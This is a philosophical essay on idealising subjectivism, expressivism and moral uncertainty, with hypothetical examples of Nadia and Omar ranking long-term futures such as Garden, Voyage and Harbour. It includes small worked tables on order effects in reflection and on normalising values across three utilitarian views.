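In Roderick Firth's version, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it, and Nadia's own reactions play no part. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them at once, has no personal interests or passions that favour anyone in particular, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Jason Kawall calls Firth's 1952 paper perhaps the best-known explicit defence of such a theory. On this view, Nadia and Omar share a standard, provided that all ideal observers would react alike. The view is close to realism, since what they happen to want makes no difference to which future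 is better.

Richard Brandt's 1979 version puts the real Nadia's desires through what he called cognitive psychotherapy. She repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the available information that bears on what she wants, and her rational desires are the ones she has afterwards. If she hates the idea of living in space only because a film frightened her as a child, thinking about the facts often enough might end her aversion. Brandt counted only information available in the person's own time. Loeb (1995) objected in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that this ties a person's good too closely to the science of her day. If the best scientists of Nadia's time thought that animals felt nothing, her indifference to a future full of factory farms might not be a mistake by Brandt's standard.

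In 1986, Peter Railton asked what the improved person would advise. She knows herself and her circumstances fully and vividly, and she makes no errors of reasoning. The standard is what she would want the actual Nadia to want. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author explain why this differs from asking what she wants for herself. Someone who would like to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look it up. Similarly, a Nadia who knew whether digital servants were conscious would have no use for research on the question, but she might well advise the actual Nadia to fund some.

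David Lewis's "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989) requires less knowledge. In his view, to value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict who wishes he had no craving for a drug doesn't value the drug. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it when imagining it as fully and accurately as possible. "We" means the speaker and people like him, so the theory lies between Firth's single standard and a separate standard for each person. Lewis admitted that people ordinarily mean more than this by "value". He thought Mackie may be right that, strictly speaking, there are no values, but that the things his own theory counts as values come close enough to deserve the name.

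People with full information would not necessarily see everything from the same viewpoint. Norlin (1995), in a review of work by the philosopher Connie Rosati, points out that how much information a theory requires is a separate question from whether its standard is the same for everyone. Nadia and Omar could both be fully informed and still have different standards.

Much of this work, including Railton's definition, is about what is good for one person. But to rank futures, we have to ask what the improved Nadia would want for the world.

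### Correcting means and changing ends

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who wants to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin. Williams used the case to argue that what a person has reason to do can depend on what they would want without their false beliefs. In a similar case from Carlsmith, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a robot that feels nothing. If he knew, he would stop caring about it. Nadia could make the same mistake on a larger scale by favouring a future of trillions of digital people who seem cheerful but have no experiences.

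In each case, the new information corrects a belief about how to achieve the person's basic aim without changing the aim itself. Explaining the mistake doesn't require a hypothetical self. The philosopher Donald Hubin would count only what people already want for its own sake, then use the facts to work out what would satisfy those wants. A simple subjectivist could do the same.

Other cases are harder. Carlsmith's Denny knows he could expect to save several lives by giving $10,000 to a malaria charity instead of buying a grand piano. He wants the piano, but he would give the money away if he imagined those lives more vividly. Cindy wants to raise average happiness, but she would switch to total happiness if she learned more about the odd implications of averaging. Both would end up with new priorities, and anyone who uses idealised preferences as the standard has to explain why these should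 overrule the old ones.

Carlsmith suspects that idealising subjectivism appeals to people partly because they confuse it with correcting mistakes about how to get what they want. Nadia's search raises a harder problem than correcting such mistakes, because she isn't sure what she should want for the distant future, let alone how to bring it about.

### Enoch's watch

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) asks what reason a subjectivist could have for idealising preferences such as Nadia's. He compares judgement to a watch. People charge a watch's battery because they want it to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were defined as whatever the watch showed, they would not have this reason. A realist can similarly say that Nadia should learn the facts and calm down before she ranks futures because this makes her more likely to see which is better. A subjectivist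 can't give this explanation, because they think there is no independent fact for her to see.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) sets out two other reasons for idealising, both of which Enoch rejects. The first is that idealised desires give more believable answers than present ones. Enoch replies that one could tailor any number of theories to give believable answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. The second is that people try to imagine an option more fully before deciding whether it is good. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there are independent values to detect. Subjectivists therefore face a dilemma, because the present desires they have a natural reason to rely on give implausible answers, and they have no good reason of their own to use idealised desires, which give better ones.

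Enoch's objection exempts philosophers who admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value. An error theorist who adopts MacAskill's translation as a replacement for moral talk is doing that, so the objection has little force against her.

Sobel replies that the other subjectivists have a reason too. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in which she tastes them. They can do this without knowing which flavour she will prefer, and without thinking that one flavour is best regardless of what she likes. They are trying to give her accurate information about how each one tastes. A desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for something else. So the idealisation does track independent facts, but only about what the options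 are like, not about which is best.

Enoch also assumes that subjectivists should start from actual desires, because only those connect a person's good to who she is. Sobel finds this unconvincing. Someone who would love butter pecan ice cream if she tried it needn't find it alien just because she doesn't want it yet, and it would be strange to avoid asking locals about restaurants for fear of acquiring new desires. Enoch has published a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked the different roles idealisation can play. In his view, subjectivism itself requires idealisation, though not the kind most subjectivists have in mind.

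Sobel's argument seems to justify giving Nadia more information. He writes about individual well-being, where the relevant facts are about what a life would be like for the person who lives it. For distant futures, the relevant facts would include what it is like to be one of the contented servants in B. But the argument doesn't justify making Nadia kinder or more consistent, or removing her "biases". Carlsmith asks what could count as a bias in someone's values if there is no independent truth about value. MacAskill's "ideal reflective process" presumably involves more than gaining information, and a subjectivist still has to justify the rest.

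### Can anyone be fully informed?

Sobel himself had raised a different problem in 1994, arguing that one experience can make another impossible. Someone who has kissed many people can no longer find out what a particular kiss would be like as their first. If an ideal adviser can judge some lives only by living them, the adviser has to live each one unaffected by the others.

According to crazy88 and a co-author, Sobel thought the most plausible method was for Nadia to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life, along with all the others, may be very unlike living it. The process might also drive her mad, or make her so used to perfection that she judged her ordinary self better off dead. Even without amnesia, Nadia would have a different idealised self for each moment of her life, and these selves might give conflicting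 advice.

Rosati doubted that such an adviser could have a personality. Norlin describes her example of someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no character left to make her prefer one. Nadia's comparison of A and B raises the same difficulty, because she would have to love servitude to know from the inside what loving it is like.

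Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that such a being is hard to imagine. He adds that the argument doesn't apply to less demanding theories, such as one that requires only that the person know everything she is capable of knowing. But if Nadia isn't capable of grasping the servants' inner lives, she could be right to prefer A by this lower standard, even if grasping them would have changed her mind.

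An idealising subjectivist defines the best future by what a fully informed Nadia would choose, so he has to say what the standard is if nobody could meet the conditions it describes. A realist doesn't need a fully informed Nadia to be possible, because he doesn't define the best future by her choices.

### Advice from a stranger

Even if such an adviser is possible, Nadia may not care what the adviser thinks. Rosati argued that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and an ideal adviser may care about other things. In Norlin's analogy, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to. Norlin says it is an empirical question whether real people would care about their advisers' wishes. Forethought's essay on convergence suggests that many would not. Someone might buy his partner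 a birthday present even though he suspects that, after endless reflection, he would spend the money on strangers instead.

Rosati also thought that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives and so can't help her decide what kind of person to become. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997) that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Nadia wishes she were braver, her adviser can take that wish into account.

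Carlsmith illustrates the worry about authority by imagining a fully informed version of himself, who he thinks would need something like a galaxy-sized brain. This "Galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world of light bouncing in complex patterns off tiny mirror-like machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain its appeal in terms Carlsmith can follow. He says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz, but when Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could create this world or one of happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe gravely warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

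By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree with Galaxy Joe if he went through the same idealisation procedure. He wonders whether Joe has seen something precious or has become an alien. One could turn an ant into a being with full information, but it would be odd to ask that being what the ant truly values. Carlsmith isn't sure what makes the human case different.

A realist who met Galaxy Joe would be just as puzzled about whether to trust him. But the realist thinks Joe is either right or wrong about the lights, while the idealising subjectivist first has to say whether Joe's procedure is the one that sets the standard.

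### Insight or brainwashing?

Subjectivists who define better futures by idealised preferences have to count some changes in what people value as improvements, such as those caused by a good argument, and others as damage, such as those caused by a blow to the head. The problem is obvious when the engineers of future B alter other people's preferences, but it also arises when Nadia tries to improve her own.

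Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that reading it would convert her too. She now regards this as brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that the novel had shown her a more compelling way to live. In another example, people who spend time in a machine that induces bliss come to see bliss as the highest good. This could be because they have become addicted or because they have discovered how good bliss is.

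One possible test is whether the method would have worked just as well with any other content. If a pattern of pixels could convince people of anything, they shouldn't trust what it convinces them of. But children become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few people call that brainwashing. The test also misses ideas that take hold because of their content. Forethought's essay mentions ideas so potent that merely considering them makes a person likely to adopt them and unable to give them up.

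For realists, insight differs from brainwashing because it brings someone closer to the truth about value, which brainwashing does only by luck. This definition may not help an altruist decide whether to read a novel that might change her values, because she can't check them against the truth directly. But an idealising subjectivist can't even define the difference until she has chosen a procedure for idealising preferences.

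### Who chooses the procedure?

Idealising Nadia's preferences by giving her full information may be less neutral than it seems. If she can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts she has now, it is unclear how more facts would help. She would still have to settle conflicts among her values. Forethought's essay lists some of the choices this involves, such as how much weight to give first intuitions and simplicity, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far to move from her starting point. She could borrow methods from science, but scientists trust those methods because they tend to lead to the truth, and on a subjectivist view there is no independent truth about what to value.

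If the facts can't select a procedure for idealising Nadia, letting her idealised self choose one is circular, because we need a procedure to determine who that self is. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one people would vote for under the best voting system. Someone could break the circle by accepting any procedure that the resulting Nadia would endorse, but that test is too easy to pass. If somebody brainwashed Nadia into wanting as many paperclips as possible, she might well endorse the brainwashing.

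The idealising subjectivist could add checks to the process of idealisation. Carlsmith suggests defining value by what ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking every step. He then wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. Wherever he stops, it seems a longer process might have caught a mistake. A realist who runs out of time still has an imperfect estimate of a truth that exists anyway, but the idealising subjectivist needs a particular stopping point, or a limit that further checking would approach, because on her view the result of the process is what makes one future better than another.

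### One person, two endpoints

Carlsmith also worries that the order in which someone learns things might affect where she ends up. Suppose Nadia is torn between Garden, the restored Earth, and Voyage, the civilisation among the stars. She cares about rootedness and discovery, and at first gives each a weight of 0.5. Her idealising procedure includes a year in a recovering forest, which raises the weight she gives to rootedness, and a year in a convincing simulation of a starship, which raises the weight she gives to discovery. The weights always add up to 1. The first year colours how she sees the second, so the effects follow two rules:

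- If a value already has at least half the weight, the experience that favours it moves its weight half of the remaining distance to 1.
- If it has less than half, the experience moves its weight only a tenth of the remaining distance.

If she starts with the forest, the weight she gives rootedness rises from 0.5 to 0.75, leaving discovery at 0.25. The starship then raises discovery by a tenth of the remaining 0.75, to 0.325, so rootedness ends at 0.675. If she starts with the starship, discovery ends at 0.675 and rootedness at 0.325. Either way, she has had the same two experiences and knows the same facts about the futures.

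Garden scores 1 for rootedness and 0 for discovery, and Voyage scores the reverse. Add Harbour, where people restore the Earth and settle a few nearby worlds, which scores 0.6 for each, and Rust, a stagnant civilisation slowly poisoning its only planet, which scores 0.1 for each. With extinction at 0, the two idealised Nadias value the futures as follows:

| Future | Forest first | Starship first |
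|---|---|---|
| Garden | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| Harbour | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Voyage | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| Rust | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The forest-first Nadia thinks Garden is best and gives Voyage only 48% of its value. If Garden is a best feasible future by her standard, Voyage isn't mostly great. The starship-first Nadia thinks exactly the reverse.

More reflection makes this worse. If Nadia repeats both experiences for ever, the weight of rootedness at the end of each round approaches 0.82 when she always starts with the forest and 0.18 when she always starts with the starship.

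Ice cream tasters vary the order of flavours because an aftertaste can hide a preference they already have. Nadia had no settled preference between Garden and Voyage for the order to hide. For a realist, at most one of her idealised selves has the right preference, though Nadia may never know which. An idealising subjectivist cannot call either preference mistaken, because idealisation is the only test and both have passed it.

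The rules in this example are invented, and real reflection may be less sensitive to order. Carlsmith allows that all reasonable procedures might lead a person to similar conclusions, though this leaves open whether different people would reach the same ones. He also points out that many useful words are vague, and that bald people exist even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. This is a good reply if Nadia's idealised selves differ only in detail, but it doesn't help much if one self's best future has less than half the value of the other's.

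### Counting only what all endpoints agree on

Nadia could count one future as better than another only if all her idealised selves prefer it. This resembles Rabinowicz's account of betterness, with her idealised selves in place of the permissible preference orderings. Garden, Harbour and Voyage are all better than Rust, but none of the three is better than another, so there is no best future. Nadia can still be wrong, for instance if she now prefers Rust to Harbour. She also still has a target, because each self values Harbour at 89% of the future that self ranks best. If no compromise like Harbour were feasible, any future she chose would fall short of mostly great according to at least one self.

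Under a unanimity requirement, though, no future would count as better than Rust if even one idealised self in a million liked Rust best. Carlsmith accepts less than unanimity. He expects that very few of his idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, and concludes that spending his resources on bricks would be a mistake. But to ignore those few, he needs a way to count selves or to disqualify some of them.

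Another option is to let the selves bargain. Drawing on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, crazy88 and their co-author describe a parliament in which versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, vote and trade. Nadia's two selves might well agree on Harbour. An equally weighted average of their values also favours Harbour, which scores 0.6, while Garden and Voyage each score 0.5. But someone has to choose the weights, the voting rules and the members. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could put insane versions of her in control.

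### Letting present preferences choose the procedure

Nadia could instead use the procedure she now trusts. Eliezer Yudkowsky took this approach in 2004 when he proposed that an advanced AI should aim at "coherent extrapolated volition" (the CEV in the title of crazy88's post). It appeals to what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and their wishes also determine how the extrapolation is done. If Nadia now wants to start with the forest, and has no doubts about the rest of the procedure, Garden is her best future.

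But Nadia may have no view about the order, or her view may depend on something as trivial as what she had for breakfast. Carlsmith also asks why her preferences about procedures should override her other preferences. If Harriet wants her colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't, both are just desires, and a subjectivist needs a reason to give the second priority. This approach also implies that Nadia's choice of procedure can't be mistaken, because there is no further standard to judge it by. Yet if she learned that the procedure would make her give up something she treasures, she might reasonably start to doubt it.

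This approach still gives Nadia a best future to find, as long as she doesn't know which future each procedure leads to. Once she has seen the table, choosing an order amounts to choosing between Garden and Voyage. If she picks the order that leads to the future she already prefers, she is back to simple subjectivism.

### Treating reflection as advice

Carlsmith concludes that a person's idealised selves can advise her but can't decide for her. He thinks idealising subjectivists tend to be too passive. They treat their idealised values as a realist treats the true values, as already settled and something they should try to approximate. But Nadia's hypothetical selves have no authority over her unless she gives it to them, and at some point she has to decide what to care about. On his view, she can still make mistakes about how to get what she values, and she can choose how much to trust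 each idealised self.

In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that idealisation is a poor definition of what is good but called it a useful heuristic. He suggested proceeding by small steps, with people at each step endorsing the next. The first might be to remove the risk of extinction or the most destructive kinds of conflict. People who were safer could then work out how to improve their thinking further, probably better than anyone can now. Carlsmith found this a reasonable process to defer to. Christiano added that even the early steps involve value judgements, since they can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires. After a few steps, he said, the hard questions would return.

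Small steps are less likely to produce a Galaxy Joe overnight, but they can still add up to a large change in Nadia. Suppose she trusts any version of herself whose weight on rootedness is within 0.05 of her own. Seven steps can take her from 0.5 to 0.82, and each self trusts the next, though the first wouldn't trust the last. Seven steps in the other direction could take her from 0.5 to 0.18.

If Nadia treats reflection as advice, "the best future" doesn't refer to anything until she decides between Garden and Voyage. She can't only promote the good *de dicto*, because eventually she has to decide what she will count as good. Until then, she can avoid Rust, learn what life in the other futures would be like, and keep them open. This fits MacAskill's nearer goal, a society able to guide itself towards near-best futures, better than it fits any attempt to discover now which future those people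 should choose.

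## How can expressivists be wrong or unsure about the best future?

When an idealising subjectivist asks which future is best, she is asking what an improved version of herself would want, and she can be wrong about that. Expressivists can't explain error so easily. On their view, Nadia voices an attitude when she says that Garden, with its modest population on a restored Earth, is the best future. If she believes a cat is on the mat when it isn't, she is mistaken, but if she only wants it there, her desire is just unsatisfied. Being 60% confident of an attitude sounds just as odd as being mistaken in one. Yet someone who promotes the good *de dicto* has to be able to think "Garden is probably best, but I may be wrong". An expressivist who can't make sense of this thought can't search for the best future, though she can still campaign for Garden.

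### Earning the right to talk of mistakes

In a project he calls quasi-realism, Blackburn starts from attitudes alone and tries to show that people who only express attitudes are entitled to say nearly everything realists say. Talk of truth is easy to account for. If "it is true that Garden is best" is just another way of saying that Garden is best, it expresses the same attitude, and so does "it is a fact that Garden is best". Nadia can also call Omar mistaken, because that only means disagreeing with him.

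*Fallibility without Facts* (Gamester 2021) points out that none of this gives Nadia a way to doubt herself. She can restate what she already thinks in grander words, but "I may be mistaken" needs another explanation. Blackburn offered one in 1998. He admires qualities such as information, imagination, maturity and coherence. He knows that people who lack them form bad opinions, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. On this account, when Nadia thinks she may be wrong about Garden, she thinks that an outlook improved by standards she admires might not include her view. To check, she uses some of her values to inspect the others, as sailors stand on some planks of a boat while they repair the rest.

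This resembles idealising subjectivism, but Blackburn doesn't claim that the improved outlook makes Garden best. He describes the state of mind of someone with doubts, and leaves the question of what makes a future best to ordinary moral argument. Expressivists therefore don't need the improvement to have an end point. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, imagines a hall of ideal observers in which he admires Irene, Irene admires Jon, Jon admires Karen, and so on for ever. If everyone beyond some point in the line accepts a moral claim, he can take it to be true without supposing that their agreement makes it true.

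### Egan's objection

In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Egan accepts that Blackburn can explain many worries about moral error, but argues that he can't explain the deepest kind. Egan calls a belief stable if the believer wouldn't give it up after any change she would endorse as an improvement. Caligula, who ranks futures by how much suffering they contain, might hold his ranking stably. Nadia can still say he is wrong, because she doesn't share his standards of improvement.

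Suppose that Nadia's belief about Garden is stable too. On Blackburn's account, thinking that it might be wrong means thinking that some improvement might make her abandon it, and stability rules that out. So she knows, before looking at any evidence, that if her belief is stable, it isn't mistaken, while Caligula's could be stable and still mistaken. Egan thinks this is smug in just the way Blackburn wanted to avoid. A realist has no such guarantee, because her belief might still be false however much she reflects.

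Blackburn replied that Egan had confused changes that Nadia would regard as improvements with changes that really are improvements. Her belief might survive all the changes she would regard as improvements but not all those that really are. Sebastian Köhler objected that Blackburn still hadn't described the state of mind Nadia is in when she thinks this about herself. Blackburn also suggested that replacing a false belief with a true one is always an improvement. But Beddor notes in *Fallibility for Expressivists* that this explains error in terms of improvement and improvement in terms of error.

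Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, thinks the objection confuses "would" with "could". Nadia can be confident that her pen would fall if she dropped it and still allow that it might not, because she hasn't completely ruled out a fairy holding it up. Similarly, she can believe that her view of Garden would survive every improvement and still allow that it might not. She would have no room for doubt only if she were absolutely certain that it would survive, and Ridge thinks such certainty is smug in anyone, expressivist or not. Gamester replies that this lets Nadia think "my view is stable, and it might be mistaken", but not "my view might be both stable and mistaken", just as she can't think that the pen might both fall and not fall.

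Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, tries to weaken the objection by asking what is wrong with smugness and how humble people should be in moral conversation. He imagines the Others, clever beings in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs seem horrible to us. He sees no point in declaring them wrong and us right, because he thinks moral argument is for people who have to live together. Gamester points out that the Others might come to Earth. Anyone planning to settle distant galaxies can hardly ignore the possibility of meeting such beings.

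Bex-Priestley accepts Egan's conclusion but denies that it is a problem for expressivism. He thinks an expressivist has to believe that if one of her own moral beliefs is stable, it is true. She doesn't know which ones are stable, so she can doubt any of them. But she can't believe that she has made a mistake that no improvement could correct. Bex-Priestley counts this as an advantage over realism, because a realist has to explain why her moral faculties work and Caligula's don't.

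Gamester agrees about Caligula, whose outlook is worse than Nadia's by her own standards. But suppose she thinks Omar's outlook is as good as hers, and that after every improvement he would favour Voyage, the civilisation among the stars, while she would favour Garden. It would be arbitrary for her to say that only he can be stably mistaken. Gamester proposes that such a case has no determinate answer, because a moral belief is determinately correct only if every starting point that Nadia would consider reasonable after successful reflection would lead to it. This removes the smugness, but the more these starting points lead to different beliefs, the fewer questions about the best future have a determinate answer.

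The dispute makes little difference to how people should search. If Nadia's mistake is stable, nothing she would count as progress could reveal it, whether she is a realist or an expressivist. But a realist might want to keep some options open even after all her reflection, in case she is still mistaken. An expressivist who agrees with Bex-Priestley doesn't have this reason for caution.

On Beddor's account, "Garden might not be best" expresses some confidence that Garden isn't best, just as "It might be raining" expresses some confidence that it is raining. The account doesn't mention improvement, so Nadia can have doubts even on the supposition that her view would survive every improvement. It also avoids an oddity in Blackburn's account, on which "Garden might not be best" means the same as "I might not favour Garden if I were improved". This is odd because expressivists usually insist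 that "Garden is not best" and "I would not favour Garden if I were improved" mean different things. But Beddor's explanation works only if there are degrees of moral confidence, which Ridge's reply also assumes.

### Being 60% sure of an attitude

Michael Smith's *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, first published in 2002, gives the standard argument that expressivists can't make sense of moral confidence. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, summarises the three ways in which Smith thinks such judgements vary:

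- Certitude: how confident a person is that Garden is better than Voyage.
- Importance: how much better she thinks it is.
- Robustness: how well her confidence would hold up against new information.

Desires seem to vary only in strength and stability. Stability can represent robustness, but strength would then have to represent both certitude and importance.

Suppose Nadia is 60% sure that Garden is better than Voyage by 0.1 on some scale of value, and 40% sure that they are equal. Omar is 10% sure that Garden is better by 0.6, and 90% sure that they are equal. Both expect Garden to be better by 0.06, so if their judgements were just preferences with that strength, the judgements would be identical. Now suppose there is a third future that both know to be better than Voyage by 0.2. Omar has a reason to investigate Garden further, because it might be much better than the third future, while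 Nadia has no reason to, because she thinks Garden is worse than the third future even at its best.

People who think that moral judgements are beliefs don't have this problem. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord explain in *Metaethical Implications* that a person's degree of belief in a moral claim can vary independently of how much importance the claim attributes to something.

In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, Sepielli (2012) argues that some forms of expressivism can meet Smith's challenge by using two attitudes, one directed at the other. Beddor illustrates this with approval and blame. Someone who is fairly sure that eating meat is slightly wrong strongly approves of blaming meat-eaters mildly, while someone who half suspects that it is very wrong moderately approves of blaming them severely. For futures, we can use Schroeder's attitude of being for something. Nadia's confidence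 is how strongly she is for preferring Garden, and the importance is the strength of the preference she is for having. Expressivists already wanted this extra structure to explain how "not" works in moral sentences. Sepielli thinks that any version of expressivism with a chance of solving the Frege–Geach problem can also meet Smith's challenge.

Putting numbers on the attitude is harder. Nobody can be more than 100% sure, but approval has no obvious maximum, and Beddor doubts that it makes sense to speak of approving to degree 0.8. Ridge once proposed measuring confidence by the strength of a motive relative to the person's other motives. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson objected that falling in love would then change a person's confidence in all her fundamental moral judgements, just by giving her a strong new motive. Ridge now hopes to avoid this by using a different attitude, a firm intention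 to reject certain standards.

Degrees of confidence also have to obey the rules of probability. If Nadia is 60% sure that Garden is better, she should be 40% sure that it isn't. Desires don't have to fit together this way, since people can strongly desire two incompatible things. Beddor therefore follows Gibbard in using plans instead. Someone can coherently want to spend the afternoon at the library and also want to spend it at home, but can't coherently plan to do both. Like confidence, plans come in degrees, since people are more committed to some than to others.

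What a degree of planning is depends on what a plan is. On one theory, planning to do something is believing that one will do it, in a way that also disposes one to try. Being 60% sure that Garden is better would then amount to being roughly 60% confident that one will prefer it. This belief obeys the rules of probability if any belief does. Beddor argues that the theory is still expressivist, because the belief has no moral content and helps to motivate action. Even so, the theory comes close to subjectivism, because it turns Nadia's doubt about the future into a doubt about her own psychology.

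Another theory treats a plan as a set of dispositions, such as dispositions to look for ways to carry it out and not to reopen the question. Nadia's plan is stronger if she would act on it in a larger share of the relevant situations, just as a statue is more fragile if it would break in a larger share of the cases in which someone drops or hits it. Simon Goldstein has argued that a rational person's degrees of planning, in this sense, obey the rules of probability. Julia Staffel has examined whether the usual arguments for those rules also work for attitudes.

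Someone might still say, "I fully plan to favour Garden, but I'm not sure it's better." On Beddor's account this is incoherent, though it sounds like something a sensible person could think. He replies that a similar sentence is a problem for every expressivist theory, whichever attitude it uses.

*Attitudinal Ambivalence* tries to explain how expressivists can be unsure by drawing on Spinoza, who compared being torn between two emotions to doubt in the imagination. Nadia may well feel drawn to both Garden and Voyage, but being torn is different from being unsure. People can feel torn about leaving home while being certain that they should go.

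Even if all these accounts failed, expressivists could still be unsure what each future would be like and which one they would favour after improving their outlook, because these are ordinary questions of fact.

### Moral uncertainty without moral facts

People searching for the best future often divide their confidence among moral theories, for example by giving 50% to the view that only total happiness matters. A realist who does this means that the view has a 50% chance of being true. But if Nadia is 95% confident that there are no moral facts, she has at most 5% to divide among theories about what the moral facts are. So this kind of moral uncertainty, taken literally, fits badly with confident antirealism.

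An expressivist can replace moral uncertainty with uncertainty about her own reflective values, as in MacAskill's translation. For example, she might think there is a 50% chance that she would care only about happiness after careful reflection. She can look for evidence about this, such as how people like her have changed their minds.

The replacement works less well when reflection has more than one possible result. Suppose Nadia knows that she would favour Garden if she visited the forest first and Voyage if she visited the starship first. She may still be torn, but she isn't missing any information. Beddor describes someone who knows every fact about life as a surgeon and life as a philosopher and still can't choose between them. Nadia needs to decide, and saying that she is 50% sure about each option would wrongly suggest that she has something left to discover.

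An error theorist thinks that "Garden is better" is never true, so she can be unsure about it only to the extent that she doubts error theory. But she can be as unsure as anyone else about what would happen in each future and what she would want after thinking for longer, and that uncertainty is enough for her to join the search.

Realists may feel that these substitutes leave out an important question. Suppose Nadia, an antirealist, knows which moral theory she accepts but wonders whether to hedge by giving some weight to other theories in case hers is wrong. A realist can object that she has no such question to ask, because by her own theory's standard the best thing to do is whatever that theory recommends, and she denies that there is a further fact about which standard is justified.

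This objection seems right if Nadia is a simple subjectivist who already knows all her preferences. If she is an idealising subjectivist, she can sensibly ask whether she would keep her theory after reflection. The chance that she wouldn't gives her a reason to hedge, much as someone who may soon move house has a reason not to spend her savings on a new kitchen. An expressivist can ask the same question if any account of moral confidence works. None of them can ask whether her standard is justified independently of everyone's attitudes, but that is because antirealists deny that there is such a fact. Realists also need to know how to hedge, and the theories they are unsure about may not tell them.

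### Putting moral theories on one scale

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difficulty with three utilitarian views. On one of them, value has no limits. On another, there is a limit to how good things can be but not to how bad, and on the last, there are limits in both directions. The views give these values to four outcomes:

| Outcome | No limits | Limits both ways | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
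| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Suppose Nadia gives each view a one-third chance of being right. The obvious way to combine the views is to average the values they assign. Common-sense utopia then gets (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3, or about 0.53, so it barely counts as mostly great.

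This average assumes that the difference between extinction and a best feasible future is equally large on all three views. The views don't support that assumption, because rescaling a view's column doesn't change how that view ranks gambles. Suppose the difference is *k* times as large on the view without limits as on the other two. The combined value of common-sense utopia, as a share of the best, is then (0.0001*k* + 1.6) ÷ (*k* + 2). This is about 0.13 if *k* is 10 and about 0.016 if *k* is 100. Common-sense utopia stops being mostly great once *k* is slightly above 1.2.

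The scale also affects what Nadia should do. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If eutopia and dystopia are the best and worst feasible futures, three ways of setting the scale give these results, with extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1:

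| How to set the scale | Common-sense utopia | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distance from extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Same distance from worst to best | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Compare the views in pairs | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The last method is to find something two views have in common. Each additional bad thing counts in full on both the view without limits and the view with only an upper limit, so it seems natural to say the worst future is equally bad on both. To do this, we have to multiply every value in the "no limits" column by 10,000. The distance between extinction and the upper limit seems to be the same on the two views with an upper limit, so their columns can stay as they are.

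Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the methods in the first two rows because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought. This made the best feasible future far better on the view without limits. Someone who treated the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future as the same on every view would have had to give that view less than a billionth of its previous weight when choosing between outcomes of a known size. It would be absurd to care less about a view because the universe turned out to be larger.

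They find variance normalisation more plausible, which equalises how much value typically varies across possible futures on each view. In their calculations, this method puts the safe option slightly ahead. They draw no strong conclusion about which method is right, but they note that both this method and the pairwise one give the view without limits more influence over choices between good futures. Someone who is unsure which of the three views is right may therefore still have a narrow target.

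A realist might hope that one of these scales is correct. If goodness is a real quantity, then rival moral theories are estimates of it, and we can compare them as we would two estimates of a planet's mass. But perhaps the only moral facts are about which prospects are better than others. Each theory is then just a ranking of gambles, and even a true ranking needn't imply anything about how much would have been at stake if another had been true.

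For an idealising subjectivist, the three views might be three sets of values she could end up with after reflection. Comparing them is like comparing a unit on Nadia's scale with a unit on Omar's. She could use her present preferences to set the scale. Suppose she is now indifferent between common-sense utopia for certain and a 20% chance of a best feasible future with extinction otherwise. If the two views with upper limits have equal stakes, *k* must be about 6. She can use that number to work out other choices, but not this one, because she got the number from it. An error theorist who asks about her reflective values is in the same position.

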